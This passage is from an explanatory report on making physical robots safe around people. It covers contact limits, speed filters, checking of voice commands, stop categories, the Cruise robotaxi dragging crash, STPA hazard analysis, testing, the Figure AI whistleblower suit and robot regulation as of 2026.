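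Both methods can fail if the sensor misses a limb. A scanner near the floor detects legs, but someone leaning over a bench may have their head and arms far in front of their feet. The 0.20-metre allowance in the example wouldn't cover an adult's full reach. The robot's own arm or a piece of furniture can block a camera's view. A robot that relies on distance alone may then hit the person at full speed, because nobody expected contact and so nobody set a limit for it.

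The table of limits covers 29 points on the body, but none is on the eyes or the larynx, which DGUV says must never become a point of contact. The table's limit of 150 newtons for the neck is based on two points, a neck muscle and a vertebra at the back. Both are much tougher than the throat, so the limit does not apply there.

DGUV wants designers to keep the head out of the robot's path even during foreseeable misuse, and Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, states in its slides that impacts to the head and neck are not currently allowed. The face limit is therefore better understood as a check on contact that designers couldn't fully rule out than as permission for robots to touch faces at low speed.

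### How solid the limits are

The pressure limits mark the point where pressure starts to hurt. DGUV set them at the third quartile of the volunteers' results, which implies that around three-quarters of the measurements had already reached the pain threshold, so contact within the limits may well hurt. The force limits are meant to prevent even minor injury, but they come from a review of 180 publications rather than tests on volunteers. The doubling for brief impacts also comes from earlier literature.

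DGUV has since published results from studies in which a pendulum and a pressing device applied impacts and pinches to more than 100 people. Fraunhofer IFF used these results to calculate new force and pressure limits for all 29 points. Its researchers consider the new limits promising replacements, but the 2025 edition kept the old ones. DGUV believes the old limits are conservative enough, which may be true for healthy adults. However, they are not precise enough to justify calculating a speed to two decimal places.

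Zanella and colleagues point out that current standards also give limited attention to sustained contact, such as guiding a person or carrying something together, which can strain muscles and joints even without a collision. A robot that helps a patient out of bed would spend most of its time in that kind of contact.

### The cost in speed

If a robot can't detect which part of the body it might hit, its speed limit has to be set for the face. If it also can't detect whether the person could be trapped, the limit has to allow for that too. For the Panda, the resulting limit is about 0.10 metres per second.

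Zanella and colleagues calculated how much faster the arm could move with better information. They computed a simulated Panda's effective mass in 20 directions at each of the points they tested on a five-centimetre grid. The specification's fixed estimate of the robot's mass alone reduced the average permitted speed to 57% of what it would otherwise be near the chest, and to 90% near the hand. A robot controlled using its mass in the direction of the collision, the body part it might hit and the fact that the person was free to recoil could move more than ten times as fast as one controlled using worst-case assumptions. This also holds for the hand and chest with the lower speeds calculated here.

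In some postures, however, the arm's true effective mass is higher than the fixed estimate, so the robot may hit harder than the calculation predicts. A more accurate model could therefore make the robot safer in some positions and faster in others.

These are calculations, and gains on a real task are likely to be smaller. Bricher and Müller tested a camera system on a KUKA arm that was driving screws. The system recognised individual body parts and, when someone came too close, slowed the arm to the contact limit for the nearest part instead of stopping it. This cut cycle time by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. Moving the arm faster doesn't reduce the time needed to tighten a screw, so a tenfold increase in permitted speed can't make the whole cycle ten times faster.

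The test involved few people and one task, and Bricher and Müller describe their system as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system. They measured its reaction time by flashing a light bulb and timing how long the robot took to slow down. The delay was longest when the bulb flashed just after the camera had taken a picture, because the computer then had to run most of its processing twice. A designer has to use that longest delay, not the average, in the separation formula.

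Misidentifying a body part could also be dangerous. In the collision model, force rises in proportion to speed, so if the system mistook a face for a chest and let the Panda move at 0.80 metres per second instead of 0.15, the robot would hit the face with more than five times the permitted force.

Other researchers have recently tried to avoid unnecessary stops without allowing faster contact. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, 2026) criticise conventional controllers for assuming that people keep moving at a constant speed. Their controller also uses the person's acceleration to predict how close the person will get while the robot makes a worst-case stop. It then adjusts the robot's speed instead of sending it on a long detour. The robot's average deviation from its planned path was 63% smaller than with the comparison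 method. This figure measures how well the robot kept to its task, so it doesn't show that fewer people would get hurt.

A simpler option is to adjust the zones around the robot. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) uses a camera to record where people actually stand, then proposes new zones and compares their cost, cycle time and use of space with the old ones. The robot stops if anyone enters the inner zone, whose boundary is at distance d₀, and runs at full speed if nobody is within the outer boundary, d₁. In between, it moves at this fraction of its full speed:

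s = (d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀)

With an inner boundary at 1.19 metres and an outer one at 2.19, a robot with a top speed of 1 metre per second would move at half speed when the nearest person was 1.69 metres away. The separation formula would still allow full speed at that distance, so slowing down gradually takes some extra time, but the robot is already moving slowly if it has to stop.

Records of where people usually stand help identify which zones cause needless slowdowns, but they don't reliably predict where somebody will go when a part jams or a colleague shouts for help. Many of the deaths described earlier began with someone going where people didn't normally stand. The separation formula should therefore determine the inner boundary, however rarely the camera has recorded anyone inside it.

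## Checking commands and stopping a robot safely

Limits on speed and force make a movement gentler, but they don't determine whether the robot should be making it. A hospital robot can move at a safe speed and still deliver one patient's tablets to another. One design rule therefore treats a model's output as a proposal that separate software must check before the motors act.

The checking software can be far simpler than the planning model, which has to handle almost any sentence. The checker handles only a short list of actions with a few details attached to each, so engineers can test it much more thoroughly. But it needs its own sources of information. If it accepts the planner's report that a patient isn't fasting, it won't catch an error in that report.

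### Five checks before the motors act

Suppose somebody speaks to the hospital robot, and the planner proposes handing a cup of tea to the patient in bed four. The checker could work through five questions:

1. Is the action permitted? "Hand over a drink" is on the robot's list, with a cup and a bed number as its details. The checker rejects anything that isn't on the list, including actions the model has made up.
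2. Is the speaker authorised? A nurse may order a drink for this patient and a visitor may not. The evidence should be something like a staff badge, because anyone can claim to be a nurse.
3. Does the current scene allow it? The patient has to be in bed and awake, with nobody between the robot and the bedside table.
4. Does it include a step that the robot can't undo? Giving medicine is one, and so is letting go of a patient. The robot should ask for confirmation just before that step, whatever the planner thinks of the risk, unlike the four-legged robot that could jump without asking.
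5. Is the command still valid? The robot may have received it several minutes ago.

Commands can become outdated when a robot has to wait a long time, for instance for a supervisor. A request for water that was fine at 9:00 may be wrong by 9:05 if a doctor has since decided to operate. Each command can include the time it was given and a time limit, perhaps a few seconds for "hand me that" and several minutes for a delivery. Once the command expires, the robot has to ask again.

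A stop should also cancel every queued command. Otherwise the robot may resume the old job as soon as somebody resets it, like the factory machines that restarted with a worker inside. Commands also need serial numbers so that the checker can discard the copy if a faulty network sends "raise the bed by ten degrees" twice.

### How VoiceGuard checks a request

VoiceGuard, the voice interface that Xiao and Cossovich built for a wheelchair-mounted arm, follows this design rule closely. A language model turns each spoken request into a packet with six fields. For "bring the cup up so I can drink", it enters the cup as the target and the user's mouth as the destination. It also enters the trained skill to use, the checks the packet must pass and a transcript for later audits.

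A rule-based program, the ToolDispatcher, then checks in order that:

1. the packet matches the fixed format for supported requests
2. it contains a clear target and destination
3. a trained skill exists for the task, and the task is authorised
4. the arm's controller is ready, the target is visible and no interruption is active
5. the step size, speed and reach stay within set limits

If the target or destination is missing or ambiguous, the system prompts the user for it. If the packet fails for any other reason, the arm doesn't move. The system logs every packet and its outcome.

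Once a packet passes, a vision-language-action model called SmolVLA moves the arm. It receives only the fixed instruction from its training, never the user's words. Each skill covers one object and one destination, and the team trained each one on 50 demonstrations in which a person controlled the arm. These restrictions limit the effects of a misunderstanding, but every new combination of object and destination needs a new skill.

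VoiceGuard covers permitted actions and the current scene fairly well. However, the paper doesn't describe any way to identify the speaker, confirm an irreversible step or expire an old command. A caregiver who said "Hey Rudi" could therefore probably command the arm. The example packet also contains nothing about temperature, so a command to bring a cup of near-boiling tea to the user's mouth could pass all five checks.

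### What the VoiceGuard tests measured

Besides the 60 spoken commands described earlier, Xiao and Cossovich tested the vision-language-action model on the physical arm, where it completed 16 of 20 deliveries. Most of the failures were missed grasps, and success varied with the lighting and background. Approving a request therefore doesn't guarantee that the arm will carry it out successfully. The results don't include how close the gripper came to anyone's face.

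The stop command bypasses the network and the language model. A detector on the laptop beside the arm listens constantly for "stop" and "pause" and sends them straight to the arm's controller. The arm halted in all 20 trials, with a median delay of 210 milliseconds from the end of the word to the last movement of a joint.

An arm moving at 20 centimetres per second would travel about four centimetres in that time. If the user needs another second to notice the problem and say the word, the arm will have travelled 24 centimetres in total, which could be most of the way from the tray to the mouth. The median also doesn't show how long the slowest stops take, which a designer has to plan for.

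Twenty successes out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. That would be far too high if a spoken command were the only way to stop the arm, particularly since all participants were lab members running trained routines with a fixed tray. Somebody with a weak voice, or with a cup at their lips, may not be able to say "stop" clearly. The arm would need another control that the user can reliably operate, such as a head switch. Xiao and Cossovich present their checks as a layer above basic protections such as collision detection and force limits, which is the right way to use them.

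### A filter on speed

The ToolDispatcher approves a task before the arm moves, but a person may lean forward a second later. A filter based on a control barrier function can keep checking during the movement. The function stays positive as long as the robot is safe, and the filter changes any movement that would reduce it too quickly.

For distance, the simplest choice is h = d − d_min, where d is the distance to the nearest person and d_min is the minimum the designer will accept. The filter lets h shrink by at most α × h per second, where α (alpha) is a constant. If the person stands still, h shrinks at exactly the robot's approach speed v, so the rule becomes

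v ≤ α(d − d_min)

With α at 1 per second and a minimum distance of 0.5 metres, a robot two metres away may approach at up to 1.5 metres per second. At 0.8 metres the limit is 0.3 metres per second, and at 0.5 metres the robot has to stop. The filter reduces any speed above the limit to the limit and leaves lower speeds unchanged. For an arm with many joints, the filter usually searches for the permitted movement closest to the one the model proposed.

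A robot that always approaches at the speed limit never quite reaches the minimum distance. If it starts two metres from the person, it would be 1.05 metres away after one second and 0.57 metres away after three.

If the person walks towards the robot at speed w, the gap closes faster and the robot has to allow for it:

v ≤ α(d − d_min) − w

| Distance | Limit if the person stands still | Limit if the person approaches at 1 m/s |
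|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 0 |
| 0.8 m | 0.3 m/s | −0.7 m/s |

The negative number means the robot has to back away at 0.7 metres per second. If there is a wall behind it, the filter has no safe option left. If the filter wrongly treats the person as standing still, it lets the robot move at 1.5 metres per second when they are two metres apart, and they can be within half a metre of each other after 0.9 seconds.

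The formula also assumes that the robot can slow down as fast as the filter requires. With α at 1, a robot moving at the limit two metres away has to brake at 1.5 metres per second squared. Doubling α doubles the allowed speed but quadruples the required braking, to 6 metres per second squared, which is close to emergency braking in a car and would spill the tea. Reaction time adds to the distance needed, as in the separation formula.

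Sensing errors can make the filter fail even if its mathematics is correct. If a camera measures 0.9 metres when the true distance is 0.8, the robot moves slightly too fast and may stop at 0.4 metres instead of 0.5. A larger minimum distance can compensate for such small errors. But if the camera measures two metres instead of 0.8, the filter allows five times the correct speed, and if the software doesn't detect the person, the filter has no distance to use and doesn't slow the robot.

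A half-metre minimum also wouldn't suit VoiceGuard, because an arm that must stay half a metre from the user can't bring a cup to their mouth. The designer would have to allow a much smaller gap and rely on the contact limits described earlier. The controller by Parma and colleagues in the previous section is a fuller version of this kind of filter.

### Three kinds of stop

When a filter can't keep a robot safe, the robot has to stop. Machinery engineers use three stop categories, which differ in whether and when the power is cut.

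| Category | Power to the motors | Fixed arm | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | Cut immediately | Brakes hold the joints | May collapse |
| **1** | Stays on until the machine has stopped, then cut | Slows down under control, then the brakes hold it | Can reach a stable position first |
| **2** | Stays on after the machine has stopped | Holds its position under power | Keeps its balance, but could move again |

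An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because category 2 leaves the motors powered. Category 0 is attractive for a fixed arm because it doesn't depend on software. Cutting the power lets spring-loaded brakes close even if the main computer has crashed.

A standing humanoid needs power to stay upright, so if a stop cuts power to its leg motors, it can fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. For comparison, when a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall topples over, its tip hits the floor at about 7 metres per second. A humanoid would probably land more slowly because its knees would buckle, but it could still weigh as much as a person. Anyone lying or kneeling beside it would be in particular danger.

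A Category 1 stop avoids the fall only if the computer, sensors and motors, any of which may have caused the emergency, still work well enough to lower the robot. Designers therefore have to choose between a stop that works despite a software fault but may drop the robot, and one that lowers it safely but needs working software.

*Built for the Real World*, by Agility Robotics, the US maker of the humanoid Digit, describes how the company ran into this problem. An early Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell when it lost communication with the controller. Engineers then put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which also works when the robot loses communication. This stop keeps the power on until Digit can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety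 of its humanoid robot Digit*.

Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the onboard controller provides safety functions at "performance level d", the second-highest of five grades. That grade allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average, which is a low rate for one robot but adds up across a fleet. If 500 robots each worked 4,000 hours a year, they would run for two million hours in total, and a safety function that only just met the grade could fail dangerously almost twice a year across the fleet. Such a failure would injure someone only if the function were needed before staff found the fault.

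### A humanoid that sits down when people come near

Agility kept its earlier humanoids behind physical barriers. In September 2026 it unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers. Pearl (2026), in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*, quotes the company's claim that the robot monitors for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

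Getting low makes sense because a robot close to the floor can't fall far. If it rests in a position that needs no balancing, it can also lose power without collapsing. Lowering its centre of mass from 90 centimetres to 30, for example, would remove two-thirds of the energy available for a fall.

But if sitting down took two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.2 metres before the robot was down, so the robot would have to detect them from further away than that. Onboard cameras alone can't do this at a blind corner. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a partnership with FORT Robotics that could help by giving the robot information from beyond its own sensors. The partnership also provides a hand-held pendant that lets a person stop the robot.

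Sitting a robot down can create new problems. It may trap the foot of somebody standing too close, or block a fire exit. A passer-by may also think it is switched off, as the nurse did with the paused robot in the storeroom. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Digit 5 uses sounds and lights or other visual signals to warn people before it moves, which should reduce that risk. The article also notes that legged humanoids are still less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar wheeled robots.

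Most of the evidence for the new system comes from the company, and a promotional video can show that the manoeuvre is possible but not how often it fails. Agility plans to ship the robot in 2027. It is also contributing to ISO 25785-1, the international standard for robots that have to balance, which is still being written. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reports that the standards for humanoids without fences are far from ready.

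### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

A robot's response to an emergency can cause further harm. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres (20 feet) while trying to pull over. The car had no passengers or safety driver.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The times below are measured from when the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

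| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal. The robotaxi, moving at about 5.5 mph, predicts that she will clear its lane and keeps accelerating |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane, blocked by oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in that lane hits her at 21.7 mph. The robotaxi is doing 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it |
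| −0.25 | The robotaxi commands braking and steering, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and misreads the collision as a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect while it is still moving |
| 5.8 | It detects a wheel slipping and begins to slow down |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

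The Nissan's driver fled. Cruise said publicly that the robotaxi "unavoidably struck" the pedestrian, but Exponent found that the car could have avoided her if it had started braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. Few human drivers would have reacted in time.

A more cautiously designed robotaxi would have responded sooner. The Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before she entered the robotaxi's lane, in full view of its camera. A car travelling at 17.6 mph can stop in about 1.1 seconds by braking hard at 7 metres per second squared, so the robotaxi could have stopped before she reached its lane. Its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility.

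### How the fallback made things worse

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), its cars would in many cases pull over out of traffic after a collision and in others stay where they were. The response depended on how the system classified the collision, based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case the system recorded a side impact and pulled the car over, although the pedestrian was underneath it.

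The misreading happened partly because the car's own body blocked its laser sensors' view of the area just in front of it. The software had also lost reliable track of her after the Nissan hit her, and was braking for an unidentified object. A map error made the problem worse because the car didn't register that it was already in the outermost lane and didn't need to pull over.

There was still plenty of evidence that something was wrong. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, and one wheel spun at perhaps 20 mph as her body resisted the car's movement. The car eventually stopped because of the wheel slip, without detecting that anyone was trapped. Koopman notes that it could otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

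After hitting a pedestrian, the Cruise robotaxi stopped for only 0.05 seconds before moving again, which was too short for a remote assistant to intervene. Remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, and one later described having seen the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation after the collision could have prevented the dragging.

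Cruise had faced strong criticism because its robotaxis repeatedly blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews. Koopman suggests that this pressure may have led Cruise to design the car to move out of its lane, although the investigations don't establish it. A car that stays in its lane can also be hit from behind. But blocking traffic for a few seconds matters little when a person may be under the car.

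### What Cruise told the authorities

Remote assistants initially described the crash as a minor collision. Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise called emergency services. A bystander called them. A contractor at the scene saw blood and pieces of skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. At 3:45 the next morning, an employee posted on an internal channel that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath.

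Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that more than 100 employees had been told of the dragging before that day's meetings with the authorities, including the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Cruise's representatives played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging, but did not mention the dragging aloud. In three meetings, internet problems probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly. City transport, police and fire officials did see it and discussed the dragging with Cruise.

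NHTSA received a copy of the video within hours, but Cruise's written reports to the agency one day and ten days later left out the dragging. Journalists saw a shorter video that ended before the dragging began. Cruise had told them that the car stopped immediately after the impact. Staff apparently believed this when they drafted the statement, but the company didn't correct it after learning it was wrong.

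Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and said the evidence didn't establish that Cruise meant to mislead them. That conclusion deserves some caution, because the lawyers interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors but none of the officials who attended the meetings. Koopman also points out that a senior Cruise lawyer and the communications director had approved a draft account that omitted the dragging. Whatever Cruise intended, officials can't ask a company to disable a dangerous manoeuvre they don't know about.

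Cruise's driverless cars kept operating after the crash. California suspended the company's permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused its driverless fleet nationwide two days later. In November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise says the car would have stayed still with the updated software.

### A fallback needs its own hazard analysis

Exponent did not identify any hardware or software failure in the Cruise car. The fallback ran as designed but used a wrong description of the collision. Fallbacks are especially vulnerable to this kind of error because they often start just after something has interfered with the sensors or the software. Designers should therefore assume that the event that triggers a fallback may also have corrupted the information it relies on.

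That means treating each fallback as a separate task with its own hazards, even if it is meant to make the robot safe. Some of the examples below involve robots discussed above.

| Fallback | What it prevents | How it could injure someone | What to establish first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car pulls over after a collision | A second crash, blocked traffic | It drags a person trapped underneath | Where everyone involved in the collision is |
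| A humanoid sits down | A fall onto someone | It traps a foot or blocks an exit | Whether the space it will occupy is clear |
| An arm freezes on "stop" | An unwanted movement | It holds a hot drink against the user's face | Whether it should back away before it holds still |
| A hospital robot stops where it is | A collision | It blocks a crash team's way in | Whether it is in a doorway |

The robot can't always work these things out in time. An arm shouldn't delay a stop while it looks for the best place to hold a cup, so designers have to choose the default in advance. For a car that has just hit something that might be a person, the default should be to stay still until someone has checked.

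A car that waits for a remote assistant may not get an answer, because the assistants may all be busy, as they were during the San Francisco blackout. The car needs a plan for this. It could keep its hazard lights on, alert the emergency services and unlock its controls for responders on the scene, but it shouldn't take the lack of an answer as permission to move.

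## Designing, testing and enforcing a safety protocol

Designers can search for dangerous fallbacks and other dangerous commands before anyone gets hurt. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In many older methods, analysts consider how each part of a machine could break. STPA also covers accidents in which nothing breaks, such as the one in the storeroom, where a paused robot trapped a nurse's hand.

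### From losses to causes

The analysis has five steps:

1. The team lists the losses it wants to prevent. For a hospital delivery robot, these include an injury to somebody nearby and harm to a patient whose care comes late.
2. It identifies the hazards that could lead to those losses. STPA uses the word for states that the designers can do something about. "A nurse runs round the corner" doesn't count, but "the robot is moving too fast to stop for a running nurse" does.
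3. It draws the control structure, a diagram of who can command what and what information they get back.
4. It takes each command in turn and asks when it would create a hazard to give it, to withhold it, to mistime it, or to apply it for too long or too short a time. STPA calls these cases unsafe control actions.
5. It works out what could cause each case, including bad information, a mistaken belief, or a correct command that the machine doesn't follow.

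Suppose the robot has stopped in a corridor, and a remote supervisor has to decide whether to send the command "resume". A simplified control structure has five controllers:

| Controller | Can command | Source of information | Possible wrong assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Remote supervisor** | "Resume" and "stop" | Camera views, alerts | The corridor is clear |
| **Nurse on the ward** | The pause button | The robot's light and display | The pause lasts until she ends it |
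| **Checking software on the robot** | Allows or blocks each movement | Scanner, cameras | An area with no detections is empty |
| **Hospital manager** | Staffing and ward rules | Incident reports | No reports means no problems |
| **Manufacturer** | Software updates | Logs from the robots | Wards use the robot as the manual describes |

The team can then turn each unsafe "resume" into a rule, with an owner and a test:

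| "Resume" is… | What could happen | Rule | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Given when unsafe** | The arm moves while a nurse is reaching behind it | The robot moves only if its sensors had a clear view of the danger area throughout the pause, or a person beside it confirms that the area is clear | Integrator | Put a dummy arm in the blind spot and send "resume". The robot must stay still |
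| **Missing when needed** | The supervisor is busy and the robot blocks a crash team's doorway | Ward staff can release the brakes and push the robot away | Hospital manager | Leave a call unanswered in a mock doorway and time how long night staff take to clear it |
| **Mistimed** | Someone steps in front of the robot after the supervisor checks the picture | The robot checks the scene again just before moving and discards any "resume" more than five seconds old | Manufacturer | Delay the network and pull a dummy into the path after the robot sends its picture |
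| **Applied too long** | Permission to pass one trolley also overrides the next stop | Each "resume" covers one stop | Manufacturer | Trigger a second stop straight after the first. The robot must wait for a new command |

The owner of a rule should be someone who can fix the problem. A supervisor can't own the rule about blind spots, for example, because the supervisor can't move the camera.

The same unsafe command can have several causes that need different fixes. A shelf may hide the nurse, or the supervisor may click on the wrong robot. The nurse may also have pressed pause because she was about to reach past the arm, while the supervisor assumed that somebody had leaned on the button. In that case both acted sensibly on what they knew, and one fix is to let only people on the ward end a pause that someone there began, much as only the worker who fitted a lockout padlock may remove it.

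Mistiming is hard to avoid because a remote picture is always slightly old. Suppose the picture takes 0.25 seconds to arrive, the supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to look and click, and the command takes another 0.25 seconds to reach the robot. In those two seconds, someone can walk about three metres. The five-second limit removes very old commands, but only the robot's last-moment check protects a person who has just walked in.

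The team also has to run the analysis on its own rules. A robot that doesn't move when its view is blocked will spend more time stuck in doorways, which makes the second case in the table more common. If each permission expired after a fixed number of seconds instead of at the next stop, it could run out while the robot was halfway through a door.

STPA doesn't estimate how likely each case is, so the team needs a separate risk assessment to decide what to fix first. It also finds only the cases its participants can think of, which is a good reason to invite a night nurse and a cleaner. Finally, it needs a list of commands, which a robot that takes open-ended requests doesn't have. For such a robot, the team can instead analyse the short list of actions that the checking software permits.

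### Testing without putting people at risk

A simulator can run the "resume" command thousands of times with people in different places, at no risk to anyone. But Perlo and colleagues describe a persistent "reality gap", in which models trained in simulation don't behave as intended in the physical world. A simulated nurse also does only what a programmer thought of, so the tests can miss unexpected actions such as hanging a coat over the scanner.

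Engineers can next feed recordings from real deliveries into the new software, with the motors disconnected, and compare its commands with what the old version did. The recordings include the coat, but they can't show how people would have reacted to movements the robot never made.

The team can test the moving robot with dummies, but dummies don't lean, grab the arm or change what they're doing, as people do. A learned detector may also recognise a standing mannequin more easily than a patient under a blanket, so the team should vary the dummies' clothing and posture, and include wheelchairs and drip stands.

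With the dummies in place, the team can stage faults by unplugging the network, covering a camera or delaying the data that a paused robot is waiting for. This is the best way to test a fallback, which may otherwise run for the first time in a real emergency. Staged faults don't cover combinations of faults that nobody thought to test. They can also overstate how quickly staff would respond in an emergency, because people respond faster when they know a drill is coming.

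A robot that correctly stays still in all 100 tests with the dummy arm could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3%. Suppose it gets 40 "resume" commands a day and somebody is in the blind spot for one in 200 of them. A 3% failure rate would then mean about two dangerous movements a year from each robot. These usage figures are invented, but a team can measure its own and work out how many tests it needs. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

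People should take part only after this, beginning with informed adult volunteers who are free to leave. The robot can carry cold water, move at reduced speed and have a padded gripper, while someone with no other task holds the emergency stop. Sessions should be short, because the person holding the stop faces the same vigilance problem as Uber's safety driver. Volunteers may behave differently from visitors because they trust the researchers to keep them safe, as the people in the smoke experiment may have done.

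The last stage is gradual release, for instance to one ward during the day, then at night, then to other wards. The hospital should decide in advance which events would send the robot back a stage, because agreeing on them is harder once everyone is used to the robot. A small release can easily miss rare accidents, since a thousand hours without an injury is still compatible with a rate of three injuries per thousand hours.

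Teams have little ready-made help for testing how robots handle honest human mistakes. Li and colleagues, whose May 2026 survey draws on more than 500 papers, call the trustworthiness of human-agent interaction in open-ended scenarios an overlooked challenge. Yet their summary of threats lists only deliberate attacks for the layer where robots act and interact with people. A robot could do well on tests built around that list and still trap the hand of a nurse who misreads a pause.

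### Keeping the protocol in force

A safety protocol can be out of date three months after it passes its tests, because the manufacturer may have changed the software or staff may have found quicker ways to work.

Anyone on the ward should be able to stop the robot without asking permission, and only a named person should be able to return it to service. Managers have to back this up, because a cleaner who gets a lecture about late deliveries after pressing the stop button will hesitate next time.

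Software updates need similar control. A nurse who has learned that the robot always waits at the door will walk in front of it, and she has no way of knowing that last night's update made it wait only when it detects someone. The hospital should hold back each update until the manufacturer has rerun the tests and staff know which behaviours have changed. If a safety fix is too urgent to wait, the hospital can slow the robot down or take it off the ward until staff have had the training.

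Logs let investigators reconstruct what happened. For a "resume" command, the log should contain the sender, the time, the software version, the image on the supervisor's screen and the result of the robot's last check. Without the image, an investigator can't tell a careless supervisor from one whose camera view was blocked.

Near-miss reports provide evidence much sooner than injuries do. Suppose a ward averages one injury per 3,000 hours of robot use and 50 near-misses for every injury. The first 1,000 hours would probably pass without an injury but produce about 17 near-misses. The ratio is invented, and common near-misses may have different causes from rare serious accidents. The number of reports also depends on how willing staff are to file them, so a rise can reflect better reporting, and a fall to zero may mean that staff have given up on writing them.

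Somebody outside the chain of command should investigate serious cases, because the people who approved a design have reasons to blame the user. The NTSB investigated the Uber crash, but the United States has no general equivalent for workplace robots. OSHA investigates mainly to establish whether an employer broke the rules. Investigators also need the full record, which regulators didn't get from Cruise's written reports.

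### The lawsuit against Figure AI

A lawsuit against Figure AI, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, alleges that the company lacked or removed many of these protections. Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, filed the complaint in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

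Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* reports Gruendel's claim that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, incident-reporting system or risk assessment for the robots. He says that in impact tests in July 2025 a robot produced 20 times the force that causes pain, and by his calculation more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. A malfunctioning robot also allegedly punched a refrigerator beside an employee and left a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door.

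Gruendel also says that the company at first supported his work on an emergency stop and then largely abandoned it. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds the allegation that someone removed a safety feature for appearance without the safety team's approval. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports an allegation that executives "gutted" a safety plan Gruendel had provided ahead of a funding round.

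Figure dismissed him on 2 September 2025, a few days after his most detailed written warnings. He says the company cited a "change in direction". A spokesperson has since said that Figure dismissed him for poor performance, and that his claims are "falsehoods" it will discredit in court.

The reports date from the first two weeks after the filing, when no court had tested the claims, and the status of the case in December 2026 is unclear. Gruendel says he received a $10,000 raise the day after the July impact test, which would be evidence against poor performance, though it wouldn't rule out problems later that summer. According to DDG, one of the California statutes he relies on presumes retaliation when an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a protected complaint, unless the employer can rebut that presumption.

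None of this would settle how dangerous the robots were. The impact figures indicate how badly a robot could injure someone, but a machine that can break a skull may be acceptable behind a fence. The refrigerator incident is more worrying if it happened as described, because an employee was within reach. Gruendel also alleges that the company had no system for tracking near-misses, so similar incidents could have happened without its knowledge.

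### The rules in December 2026

American employers must keep their workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA has no regulation written specifically for robots, so it relies on this general duty and on its rules for machinery, including guarding and lockout. The lockout rule requires retraining when a change in equipment creates a new hazard. A software update could count as such a change. Employers don't have to report near-misses to OSHA, but they must report a work-related death within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours.

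These duties protect employees, including the nurse and the technician, but the patient and his visiting daughter have to rely on other law, such as the rules on negligence and defective products.

Voluntary standards fill in some of the detail. ANSI lists a 2026 addition to the American standard for industrial mobile robots that describes what users must do to run the robots safely in their particular surroundings. OSHA can't fine an employer simply for ignoring a voluntary standard, but it can use one as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard.

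The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but they need an outside body if a system with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning performs a safety function. A hospital robot with a conventional laser scanner wouldn't need one on that ground, even if a language model plans all its deliveries. It also isn't obvious whether "self-evolving behaviour" covers a model that stops learning before it goes on sale.

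The regulation deals with software changes more directly than the American rules do. If a hospital or its contractor alters a robot in a way the manufacturer didn't plan, and the change creates a new hazard or a greater risk that calls for new protective measures, whoever made the change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. Machines must keep a record of safety-software versions for five years after each upload, and those with self-evolving control systems must also keep data on their safety-related decisions for one year.

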